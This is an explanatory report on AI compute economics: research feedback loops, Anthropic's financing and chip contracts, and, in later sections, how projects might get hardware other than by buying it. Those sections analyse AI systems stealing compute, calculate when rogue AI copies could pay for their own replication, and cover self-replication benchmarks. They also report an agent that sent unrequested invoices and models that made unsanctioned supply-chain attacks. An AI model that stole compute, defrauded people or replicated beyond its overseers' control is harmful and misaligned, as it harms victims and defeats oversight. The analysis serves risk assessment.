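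Tadepalli's model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. In the 1,000-chip example, it counts the chips that run copies but not the chips those copies need for experiments and training. If experiments are hard to replace, fewer simulations would end in an explosion. The two papers are otherwise compatible. A loop can be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 and become strong enough later, and both calculations depend most on a return to research that is very close to 1.

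### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied the loop from inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

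METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, so compute growth could not explain the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. People still directed the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

The result doesn't show that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's hardware was still expanding very fast, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. AI labour added to the effect of that expansion, and METR couldn't observe either one alone.

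Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress only doubled. METR treated the reports as very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls. But even if the twelvefold gain were accurate, progress might only double if researchers had to wait for experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute, and equal contributions from each at the start, 12 times the labour yields 1.85 times the research. This match is only suggestive, because inflated answers would also explain the gap.

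The twelvefold figure was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model, Claude Mythos 5. If the doubling were real and the newer model scored no more than five points higher, the increase would meet the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% average for the preceding period could therefore understate how strong the loop was by late 2026.

METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how near the company was to running short of experimental compute. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic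 co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the details could help others go faster. The index favours tasks with easily verified answers, so progress on other work may have been slower.

### Better software and the demand for chips

Better software makes each chip more valuable, because the chip does more work per hour. It also lets a developer make progress without buying more chips. Which effect is larger depends on what the developer wants to achieve and how soon.

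A task costs about 40% less on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, because the price is lower and the model is more efficient. Anthropic says it preserved its profit margins. A saving this large frees many chips, and customers will bring enough new work to more than fill them only if demand is elastic. If it isn't, a company that also does research can use the spare chips for experiments. Research therefore supports demand for chips even when customers want little more AI work.

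In research, more efficient software acts like a larger stock of hardware. If software efficiency grows at Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, a developer that bought no chips could still multiply its AI research labour tenfold in two and a half years. If its chips also tripled each year, it would take about 14 months. How much the developer will pay for the new hardware depends on the value of saving those 16 or so months, which could be high if they give it a lead over rivals. A developer with no rivals might prefer to wait for the software.

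If experiments limit the pace of research, software that only makes copies of the AI system more productive does little to replace chips. It makes each chip used for experiments more valuable, since better researchers get more out of every trial. Software that reduces the compute needed for training can replace some new hardware, because the same cluster can then run more trials.

A developer near the point of self-sustaining acceleration could thus speed up without buying more chips, so the split of its hardware between customers and research would reveal more than its purchases. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose this split to independent auditors and move compute from improving capabilities to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share used for capabilities, starting in January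 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

A developer might lose less from such a shift than it seems, because the chips would still earn money. In the example with 100,000 chips, cutting research from 36,000 chips to 15,000 lowers the total value of the work by only about 3%. That figure leaves out any ground the developer would lose to competitors that kept their research chips. Larsen and Dean think the extra year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to put more lasting controls in place.

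## Paying for expansion before the returns are known

A developer can buy chips with revenue from its AI system or with money from investors who expect the system to earn more later. The financing loop is the cycle in which new chips help produce a better system, the better system earns more, and the earnings pay for more chips.

Anthropic has paid for compute with both revenue and investors' money. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure but took in $4.6 billion, according to Inc. Russia, so investors covered the difference. By the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was well above its compute bill, but it still raised more from investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's own proceeds from its November share sale at about $79.4 billion, enough for two years of compute at the third-quarter rate. The company's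 market value of around $2 trillion was about 30 times its annualised revenue, a price that makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

### The loop in symbols

Cunningham and colleagues added financing to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They use these symbols:

- C is the capability of AI systems, and Y is the revenue of one developer (or the output of a whole economy).
- A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is the rate at which researchers improve it.
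- T is training compute, D is data, E is experimental compute, and K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers.

If ε(Y,C) is the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability, and so on for the other pairs, progress accelerates by itself when the sum of these three loops exceeds 1:

| Loop | Strength |
|---|---|
| Software | ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)] |
| Revenue buys training compute and data | ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] |
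| Revenue buys compute for research | ε(Y,C) × ε(C,A) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)] |

Cunningham and colleagues found the software loop too weak to sustain itself. The other two loops both start with ε(Y,C), so they vanish if better AI brings in no money. They also rest on the assumption that spending on each kind of compute rises in proportion to revenue. For a single firm, the model also assumes that the firm's purchases barely affect chip prices, which was doubtful in 2026.

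Nobody has measured the two financing loops, but a rough calculation suggests that they matter. Multiplying the earlier estimates of a 9% research gain per point of capability and a factor of 6.5 puts the software loop at about 0.6, so financing would have to add 0.4 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues define efficiency as a saving in training compute, so 1% more training compute adds as much capability as 1% more efficiency, and the factor of 6.5 applies to both. Training compute alone would then add the 0.4 if each point of capability raised revenue by about 6%.

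Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its models gained about 16 points over a broadly similar period, or 18% more revenue per point. Much of that growth came from added hardware, new products and customers who were still learning what AI could do for them, all of which ε(Y,C) should exclude. But if better models accounted for even a third of the growth, the sum would be close to 1.

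Such a loop could still take years to have much effect. A developer can run an improved algorithm on its installed chips as soon as the algorithm is ready, but to turn revenue into capability it has to win customers, sign a contract for hardware, wait for someone to build it, and then train a model on it. Cunningham and colleagues left the financing loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect them to be slower. Investors can shorten the loop by paying before the revenue arrives, though they can't do much about the construction time.

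### Ordering before demand is known

A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so a developer has to estimate in 2026 how many customers it will have in 2028. Suppliers are unwilling to bear the risk that the estimate is too high. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and then used less than 80% of it. Suppliers therefore want long contracts with minimum payments, which leave the developer with the loss if demand is weak.

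Anthropic has signed many of these. The published totals differ widely, mainly because they come from successive versions of its prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on the September draft, gives a total of at least $518 billion over a decade, with about 80% payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. The deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up that 80%. The rest was a SpaceX deal that Anthropic could largely cancel at 90 days' notice and a smaller deal with the chipmaker AMD.

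Tom's Hardware reached roughly $800 billion from the public filing of 26 October. The additions account for the whole gap:

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Six deals in the September draft | 518 |
| New deals with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda | 86 |
| Larger deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google | 53 |
| Estimated payments for Google-designed chips delivered in 2028–2031 | 125–150 |
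| Total | 782–807 |

The larger total mixes fixed minimums with upper limits and estimates, so it isn't the amount Anthropic must pay. A week later, the company published its own figure of $895.4 billion, which includes deals it had not described before. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $213.8 billion of this is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that still have unmet conditions. The remaining 76% is firm, close to the share in September. Contracts without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

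Half of the $895.4 billion is due by the end of 2030. Payments total $69.8 billion in the first 12 months, about equal to a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, and then average about $116 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). That would comfortably cover these payments, but revenue would have to nearly triple from its third-quarter pace.

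### Amodei on buying too much

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 podcast that buying too much compute could bankrupt the company. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Two more years of such growth would bring it to about $1 trillion, so Amodei could in principle have ordered $1 trillion of compute to start at the end of 2027. But he said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*, 2026). Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, quotes a similar warning that the company would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

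Errors in a forecast growth rate compound. Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue orders hardware on the assumption that revenue will grow tenfold each year. If revenue grows fivefold instead, the company will have $250 billion of revenue after two years, a quarter of the $1 trillion it planned for.

Amodei was confident that AI systems as able as Nobel laureates would exist within a few years, but he worried about the uncertainty over how soon they would bring in money. Even if AI found a cure for a disease, nobody could sell the drug before trials and approval. A developer can therefore go bankrupt even if it is right about the technology.

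Actual growth soon came close to the fivefold case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after 144% in the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter is a little under fivefold a year. Anthropic survived the slowdown easily because it had not ordered enough computing capacity for tenfold growth, and its commitments are spread over nearly two decades.

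Anthropic had ordered too little compute. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of compute, about half of its total, under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. This was the main reason Anthropic made an operating loss.

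### How much to order

A standard rule from inventory planning balances the two mistakes. Suppose a unit of capacity costs c whether or not anyone uses it, and brings in revenue r if there is enough demand to fill it. One more unit is worth ordering as long as

r × (probability that demand exceeds capacity) > c.

The developer should therefore stop when

probability that demand stays below capacity = (r − c) ÷ r.

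When profit margins are large, a developer loses much more by turning a customer away than by leaving a chip idle, so it should order enough chips for a level of demand that will probably not occur.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute can serve as an estimate of r, with c set at $1. To turn the probabilities into chip orders, suppose the developer's middle forecast is 100,000 chips, with roughly a two-thirds chance that it will need between 50,000 and 200,000.

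| Measure | Revenue per dollar | Probability at which to stop | Chips to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 | 52% | 103,000 |
| All compute, third quarter of 2026 | $1.71 | 42% | 86,000 |
| Compute for paying customers, first half of 2026 | $6.84 | 85% | 207,000 |

The third-quarter figure comes from the costs in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

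The best order more than doubles when the calculation leaves out research. The $6.84 figure fits better for a chip that will only serve customers, since serving one more customer requires no extra research. Over several years, though, the lower figures are more accurate because revenue also has to pay for research. A developer that stopped research would soon lose its customers to better models.

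All three figures are averages, but the rule depends on the revenue from the last unit. If the developer has to cut prices to fill more capacity, the last unit brings in less than the average. For a sole seller facing a demand elasticity of 2, it brings in half the average. The 85% then falls to 71% and the 52% to 4%, so on the all-compute figure the developer should order almost nothing beyond what it is certain to need.

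The rule also treats idle capacity as worthless. If the developer can use spare chips for research or rent them out, recovering an amount s per unit, the stopping probability becomes

(r − c) ÷ (r − s).

If s is 50 cents, the figure rises from 52% to 68%. Using spare chips for research is more dependable than renting them out. Rents are likely to be low when a developer has chips to spare, because weak demand for AI would leave its rivals with spare chips too.

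A developer that runs short of chips can sometimes rent more at short notice, as Anthropic did. In that case, ordering too little costs only the premium for late capacity. If late capacity costs p, and p is below r, the stopping probability is (p − c) ÷ p. A premium of 50% gives 33%, or about 74,000 chips in the example. Renting works only while someone has chips to rent, and almost nobody did in the spring of 2026. A developer that can't rent loses the immediate sale and may also lose the customer for good, because usage limits and outages can drive customers away, a risk that Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes.

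Finally, the rule maximises average profit without accounting for the risk of ruin. A company that would not survive the worst tenth of outcomes has reason to order less than the rule implies, and how much less depends on its cash. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale. If demand arrived a year late, a company with reserves that large could pay for a year of idle chips and use them for the rest of the lease, but a company with little cash would fail before its customers came.

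### Tenfold steps or one leap

A developer can expand in stages instead of placing one large order. Epoch AI expects most investors to prefer this, increasing compute about tenfold at each stage and deciding whether to continue after seeing the results. It cites the disbelief that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion of compute and is considering a thousandfold expansion, to $1 trillion. It can buy all the hardware at once or expand tenfold at a time. Each tenfold step has a one-in-three chance of adding only useless hardware, in which case any further expansion is useless too. Either way, the developer has a 30% chance of ending with $1 trillion of useful hardware. On average, buying everything at once wastes $686 billion, while expanding in steps wastes $156 billion because the developer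 can stop after the first failure.

Expanding before the returns are known saves time. If three successive expansions take two, three and four years to build, a developer that completes each before starting the next finishes after nine years. One that starts all three at once could finish in four. The slower developer also learns about returns later at each stage, because larger projects take longer to produce them. Epoch AI notes that better forecasts of AI's economic value might let investors commit before they see the returns.

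A contract can let a company reserve the hardware for a large expansion without promising to pay for all of it. Anthropic, for example, can leave its SpaceX deal at 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027. But SpaceX can also end the deal and rent the chips to someone else.

### Investment in models of the whole economy

*GATE* strongly supports large investment up front, with $25 trillion invested immediately. In its model, an imaginary planner chooses investment for the whole economy to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each share of human work, so it doesn't need to wait for evidence that AI is worth the investment.

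GATE does make haste expensive. For ordinary capital, and in a similar way for compute, the cost of an expansion is

cost = I + a × I² ÷ (2K),

where K is the existing stock, I is the amount added in a year, and a is roughly the number of years in which the stock could double without much strain. If a is one year and the stock is worth $100 billion, adding another $100 billion in a year costs $150 billion. Adding $900 billion costs almost $5 trillion. The planner will pay such prices when the prize is the automation of all work.

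An optional part of the model removes the planner's foresight, so the planner considers several possible paths of automation that look the same at first. On one path AI eventually does every task, and on the others progress stops before that. For example, the planner might assign a 50% probability to full automation, 25% to a halt at 20% of tasks, and 25% to a halt at 50% of tasks. When AI passes 20%, the planner rules out the early halt, and the probability of full automation rises to 50 ÷ 75, or 67%. When AI passes 50%, it rises to 100%. Investment starts lower or later than in the basic version and picks up as the uncertainty disappears. The same reasoning applies to expanding in tenfold steps, where part of the spending at each step buys information.

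Even here, GATE's designers assume that the path to full automation is the true one, so caution can only delay success. The model therefore can't show what happens to investors whose confidence proves wrong. Its planner also counts benefits to everyone, whereas a company can justify investing only by the share it expects to collect. Another option in the model lowers the perceived return to research to account for this difference. For both reasons, the $25 trillion is better read as an estimate of what AI might be worth to society than as a forecast of what companies will spend.

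Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, an early formal model of a rapid transition to advanced AI, takes a simpler approach to the same question by assuming that investors "wake up" once AI can do a noticeable share of tasks, after which spending on AI grows faster. This faster growth is an input to Davidson's model, whereas in GATE it follows from the planner's calculations. Davidson's model is therefore easy to adjust to observed behaviour, but it can't be used to judge whether investors would be wise to spend so much. The rush of orders in 2026, after businesses began to use agents widely, looks more like the reaction Davidson assumes than the spending of a planner who foresaw the demand.

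### The dispute over a bubble

Sceptics think developers have ordered more hardware than their customers will pay for. They point to slower growth and falling prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or roughly a tenth. Good, cheaper models come out every month, including open-weight ones that anyone can download and run. Observer's article argues that several models do equally well on most business tasks, so firms choose the cheapest, and that many large firms still use AI only for basic jobs that older models can handle. If those firms are slow to expand their use of AI, Anthropic will be paying for idle computers.

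Some investors had similar doubts. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that AI shares weakened in the autumn amid concern about capital spending and demand. Anthropic's shares still sold at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and opened at $111.50.

The usual reply is that cheaper AI leads people to use more of it. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, estimates that a model that reasons before answering uses about 100 times as much compute as one that answers immediately, and that an agent uses more than 1,000 times as much. It adds that law, finance and healthcare have only begun to use AI at scale. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, which invested early in Anthropic, argues that even if models improved 20–30% more slowly, the business would hardly change, because more users and longer-running agents would still use all the available chips. Menlo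 has a strong interest in this being true because its stake in Anthropic is worth about $14 billion, according to Inc. Russia.

Slower growth is weaker evidence of a bubble than it seems, because Anthropic was short of compute throughout the period, which may have held its revenue back. Lower prices don't prove that demand was weak either. Some of Anthropic's price cuts passed on savings from more efficient models, and the expert in Scientific American observed that AI companies would rather limit each customer's use than raise prices. The outcome will be clearer when the large deliveries of 2027 and 2028 arrive and chips are no longer the obvious limit.

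More use brings in more money only if demand is elastic, and even then the money may not go to the companies that signed the contracts. If customers move to open-weight models on rented chips, total use could grow tenfold while a developer with $100 billion a year of fixed payments goes bankrupt. Elastic demand for AI makes it likely that somebody will use the hardware, but it is much weaker evidence about who will earn enough to pay for it.

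The first of these matters more for the number of copies that could eventually run. A bankrupt developer's chips would still work, and its creditors would want to rent or sell them quickly. A collapse in AI investment would slow the construction of new data centres, but for a few years it would also leave a large stock of cheap hardware for whoever had the next capable system.

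## Obtaining resources by means other than purchase

A project that can't pay for more chips, or can't find any to rent, may still get them. A government or a larger company might provide them. The AI system might earn money and spend it on hardware itself. Or someone might run the system on other people's machines without permission. All of these have costs, and one formula makes them comparable with ordinary rent:

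expected cost per usable chip-hour = (payments + effort + probability of detection × loss on detection) ÷ usable chip-hours.

A chip-hour is usable if the chip can do the work the project needs. A rented H100 is usable nearly all the time and its user doesn't have to conceal the work, so each usable hour costs only the rent, about $2.74 in October 2026.

### Hardware from a state or a partner

A government could supply more hardware than anyone else. In a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant imagined an AI system running on $100 million of hardware, and a large government spending another $100 billion to run more of it, a thousandfold increase. That $100 billion would buy 3.3 million H100s at $30,000 each, three times as many chips as OpenAI had in 2025.

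Nobody keeps a large reserve of AI chips, so a government that needed many quickly would have to take them from companies already using them. Some governments have legal powers that would help. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president put government orders ahead of commercial ones. An AI project could start using chips in working data centres within weeks, because it would mainly have to copy its weights onto them and adapt its software. New chips would take much longer. A government can speed up permits for land and power, but it still has to wait for lithography machines. In the first year or two, it can therefore give one project a much larger share of the hardware, but it can't add much to the total.

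Hardware provided by a state still has an opportunity cost. If 100,000 chips would otherwise rent for $2.74 an hour each, moving them to a government project displaces about $200 million worth of other work a month. The developer also gives up some of its independence, because the government can decide what runs on the hardware and can take it back.

A company that provides hardware usually wants a share of the project in return. Suppose a partner lends a start-up 10,000 H100s for a year, which would cost $240 million to rent, in exchange for a tenth of the business. If the business turns out to be worth $5 billion, the founders have given up a stake worth $500 million, or about $5.70 per chip-hour, which is about twice the market rent. But a start-up without $240 million could not have rented the chips.

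### Theft as an investment

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that it may make sense for an AI to steal poorly defended computing resources, depending on its preferences, its abilities and the society around it. Economists already analyse the returns on illegal investments, and the same method works here. The return is the value of the extra computation, minus the effort of getting access and the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

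Suppose that $50,000 of effort gives access to 1,000 chips for an average of 100 hours before the owner notices, and that the chips are usable half the time. This yields 50,000 usable chip-hours. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that investigators find out who was responsible. The cost then depends almost entirely on what the user has to lose:

| Who uses the chips | Loss on detection | Expected cost per usable chip-hour |
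|---|---|---|
| An AI system outside anyone's control | only the chips | $1 |
| A small group | $1 million | $3 |
| A company worth $2 trillion | $20 billion, or 1% of its value | $40,000 |

These figures are invented, but the differences between them are so large that more accurate ones would probably not change the order. For the company, theft would be cheaper than renting only if the chance of detection were below about one in 230,000. An AI system that nobody controls can't go to prison or pay a fine, so the law can deter it only by taking away its hardware. Its loss would be larger than in the table if one discovery led investigators to its other machines.

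Stolen computing time is also less useful than rented time. Most computers have no AI chips, and running one copy of a leading model takes a few dozen chips with fast connections between them. Google's lease from SpaceX, at about twice the spot price, suggests how much such chips are worth. A thief would also have to put the model's weights on someone else's machine, where the owner might find and copy them. That risk alone could rule out theft for a company whose main asset is its weights.

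The risk of discovery also limits how much computation a thief can get. Suppose every 100 chips taken add one percentage point to the daily chance of discovery. With 1,000 chips, the chance is 10% a day, so access lasts ten days on average and yields 10,000 chip-days. With 5,000 chips, the chance is 50% a day and access lasts two days on average, which also yields 10,000 chip-days. Taking more chips delivers the computation sooner but doesn't increase the total. A developer with a million chips gets as much in about 15 minutes. The limit is weaker if the chips belong to many owners who don't tell each other about intrusions, because one owner's discovery doesn't end access to the others' chips.

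AI systems have already attacked real machines outside the limits of their tests, according to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). But after getting into a machine, a system would still have to run a large model there for weeks without the owner noticing, which is a different problem.

Theft could still matter because it is fast. In Yudkowsky's scenario of an intelligence explosion, the AI buys or steals access to far more hardware, so it can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky illustrated how much such delays matter with the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Each neutron in it led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction took two minutes to double because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If each neutron had led to an average of 1.0006 immediate ones, the reaction would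 have doubled every tenth of a second.

The reactor arithmetic also applies to AI, although Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI. As long as a project can reach more existing machines to take over, it avoids the delay of building new ones.

### What 10,000 chips are worth to different projects

Stolen hardware, like stolen money, would help a small project far more than a large one. Stealing 10,000 chips would leave a project that had 1,000 with eleven times as many, but would give a developer with a million chips only 1% more.

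If both projects normally tripled their hardware each year, the small one would need 2.2 years to add 10,000 chips and the large one just over three days. The large developer could also rent 10,000 chips for $240 million a year, about 1% of what it would pay to rent the million it already has. It would make no sense for it to risk its customers and contracts to save three days. The small project, whose chips are worth around $30 million, can't afford the rent.

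Cheap illicit hardware therefore matters most to small groups and to AI systems running outside anyone's control. Neither could match a leading developer this way, but 11,000 chips could still run about 160,000 digital workers at the ratio in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, with the same very wide margin of error. The group would also need a capable model, which it could steal, or download if a developer had published the weights.

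### When an uncontrolled system could spread

A 2024 METR analysis considered the threat of "rogue replication", in which AI systems get out of their developers' control, earn money, acquire hardware and avoid shutdown. A system that could afford to do this might not try to.

To spread, each copy must on average pay for more than one new copy before someone shuts it down:

new copies per copy = (daily earnings − daily running cost) × days before shutdown ÷ cost of starting a copy.

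Suppose it costs $500 to start a copy, and each copy lasts 30 days. If a copy earns $10 a day more than it costs to run, it pays for only 0.6 new copies, and the population dies out. At $20 a day it pays for 1.2, and the population grows by a fifth each generation. The number of new copies each copy pays for corresponds to the 1.0006 in the reactor.

Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes Automaton, a program released in February 2026 that starts with a cryptocurrency wallet and has to pay for its own servers and computation. It stops if the wallet is empty. If it makes a profit, it can create a copy of itself and put money in the copy's wallet, but that profit depends on customers paying for something it produces.

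An agent that buys tokens from a developer pays only for what it uses, but the developer can close its account. An agent that rents hardware avoids this risk, but it has to pay for a whole set of chips before the first copy can work. Running a leading model on 30 chips at $2.74 an hour each would cost nearly $2,000 a day, although the same chips could serve many copies. A smaller model costs much less to run. In the experiment with parallel agent teams, four chips ran about ten agents, which would cost roughly $26 a day per agent at the H100 rent.

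Stolen hardware would reduce the running cost but would probably also lead to an earlier shutdown. It would help the system spread only if the savings outweighed the lost running time.

### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether models have the separate skills they would need to replicate themselves. Its 20 tasks fall into four groups: obtaining model weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute, and keeping it running there. The tasks include buying computing capacity from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks required for financial services.

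The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at simplified versions of the early steps, getting money and compute, but had trouble copying themselves onto the hardware and staying there. The institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

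If a system had to complete four stages and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed only 13% of the time. At 90% for each stage, it would succeed 66% of the time. A moderate improvement in the separate skills could therefore change success from unlikely to probable. A system that could retry failed steps would do better, unless its failures alerted someone.

The models in these tests are now more than a year old. If METR's time horizons have kept doubling every 131 days, they have grown more than tenfold since then. The tests gave a fair picture of how weak models were at later stages in 2025, but they are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

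### Agents running businesses

Several companies have given AI agents real money and businesses to run. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real workplaces, has run the longest of these trials. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and schedules two human employees.

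etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the shop's budget was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about as much. Sales averaged around $130 a day, while rent was $250 a day. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Some of the agent's decisions made this harder, such as charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

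The Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened with another agent, Mona, started better, taking in about $4,800 in its first two weeks (Дукач, *Как ИИ управляет реальным бизнесом*). But by November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the tokens cost at least as much as the café earned (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Early customers may have come out of curiosity.

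Shops are a hard test, because an uncontrolled system is unlikely to choose a business with rent and staff. Online work is closer to what it might do. Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours to make the business grow. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent made several sound changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, with no new revenue. The trial lost $447. Only about $100 of that came from the agent's budget, so running the model probably cost most of the rest.

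*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a second trial, in which seven models had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each had a computer, an email address, a way to take payments and $300 in a bank account. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 real visitors, but earned nothing. They spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on inference, which was $400 of inference per agent. Almost all of them chose to wait for most of the time, and one waited for more than 40 hours without a break.

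Other agents have earned very small sums. One that a developer left to run alone won about $5 in prizes in 30 hours, according to OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*. That would rent an H100 for less than two hours. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes agents that email people asking for paid freelance work to cover their token budgets. The $8 would rent an H100 for about three hours, but Bronsdon paid it largely out of curiosity, so not many agents could support themselves this way.

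The most favourable case is an AI-run vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked the agent into steep discounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that it was doing very well six months later. Petersson has an interest in the result, and an office full of people who enjoy AI experiments is an unusually easy market. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a similar machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock.

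Simulations allow a fairer comparison with people. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and must handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Even the top models earned a small fraction of that.

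The agents in these trials had help that an uncontrolled system would lack. People signed the leases, opened the bank accounts and legally employed the staff. Andon Labs stepped in several times when Luna overlooked labour law. A clerk at the shop said "It's almost like I'm running the store" in an *IEEE Spectrum* interview that Slashdot quotes.

However, an uncontrolled system could make money in ways that the companies stopped in their trials. In the second Bottleneck Labs trial, an agent using the model Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs ended the run and cancelled the invoices. The average invoice was $247, so two payments would have covered an average agent's inference bill. etailment reports that Petersson has also mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. Banks and payment companies would probably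 close a persistent fraudster's accounts, but the trial earned nothing partly because Bottleneck Labs stopped it.

The trials also provide little evidence about whether AI can do valuable work. Anthropic's customers pay billions of dollars a quarter for what its models produce. But those customers already know what they need, supply the necessary information and check the results. An agent working alone has to find someone with a problem and persuade that person to trust it, and the agents in these trials mostly failed at that stage.

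Cheaper AI will make the financial test easier to pass. Each agent in the second trial used about $130 of inference a day. If the cost of the same performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, that daily cost will drop to about $10 by late 2027. An agent would then need only a few small jobs a week to cover its costs.

But the costs of an uncontrolled system's competitors will fall too. If many sellers offer the same work, the price falls towards the cost of the hardware, as in Hanson's model. Customers can buy that work from companies with contracts and a reputation, so an uncontrolled system would have trouble charging enough to pay for new copies. It could avoid this problem by committing fraud or stealing hardware, since neither requires it to offer customers better value than legal sellers do. A system that depended on these methods would grow only until its victims tracked it down.

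## AI systems that seek resources for their own goals

An AI system that can earn money or break into computers will use those abilities to gather hardware only if more hardware helps it achieve a goal. Several writers have argued that more hardware would help with nearly any goal. In this argument, a system "seeks" something if it chooses actions that make that thing more likely, whether or not it has any feelings about it.

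### Why almost any goal could lead to more hardware

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to search for moves, and with more money it could buy chess books and hire tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it would do both if that led to more wins.

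Omohundro expects an AI system with its own goals to prefer getting resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them. It would also divide them among its uses so that an extra unit would bring the same return in each, as a developer does with its chips.

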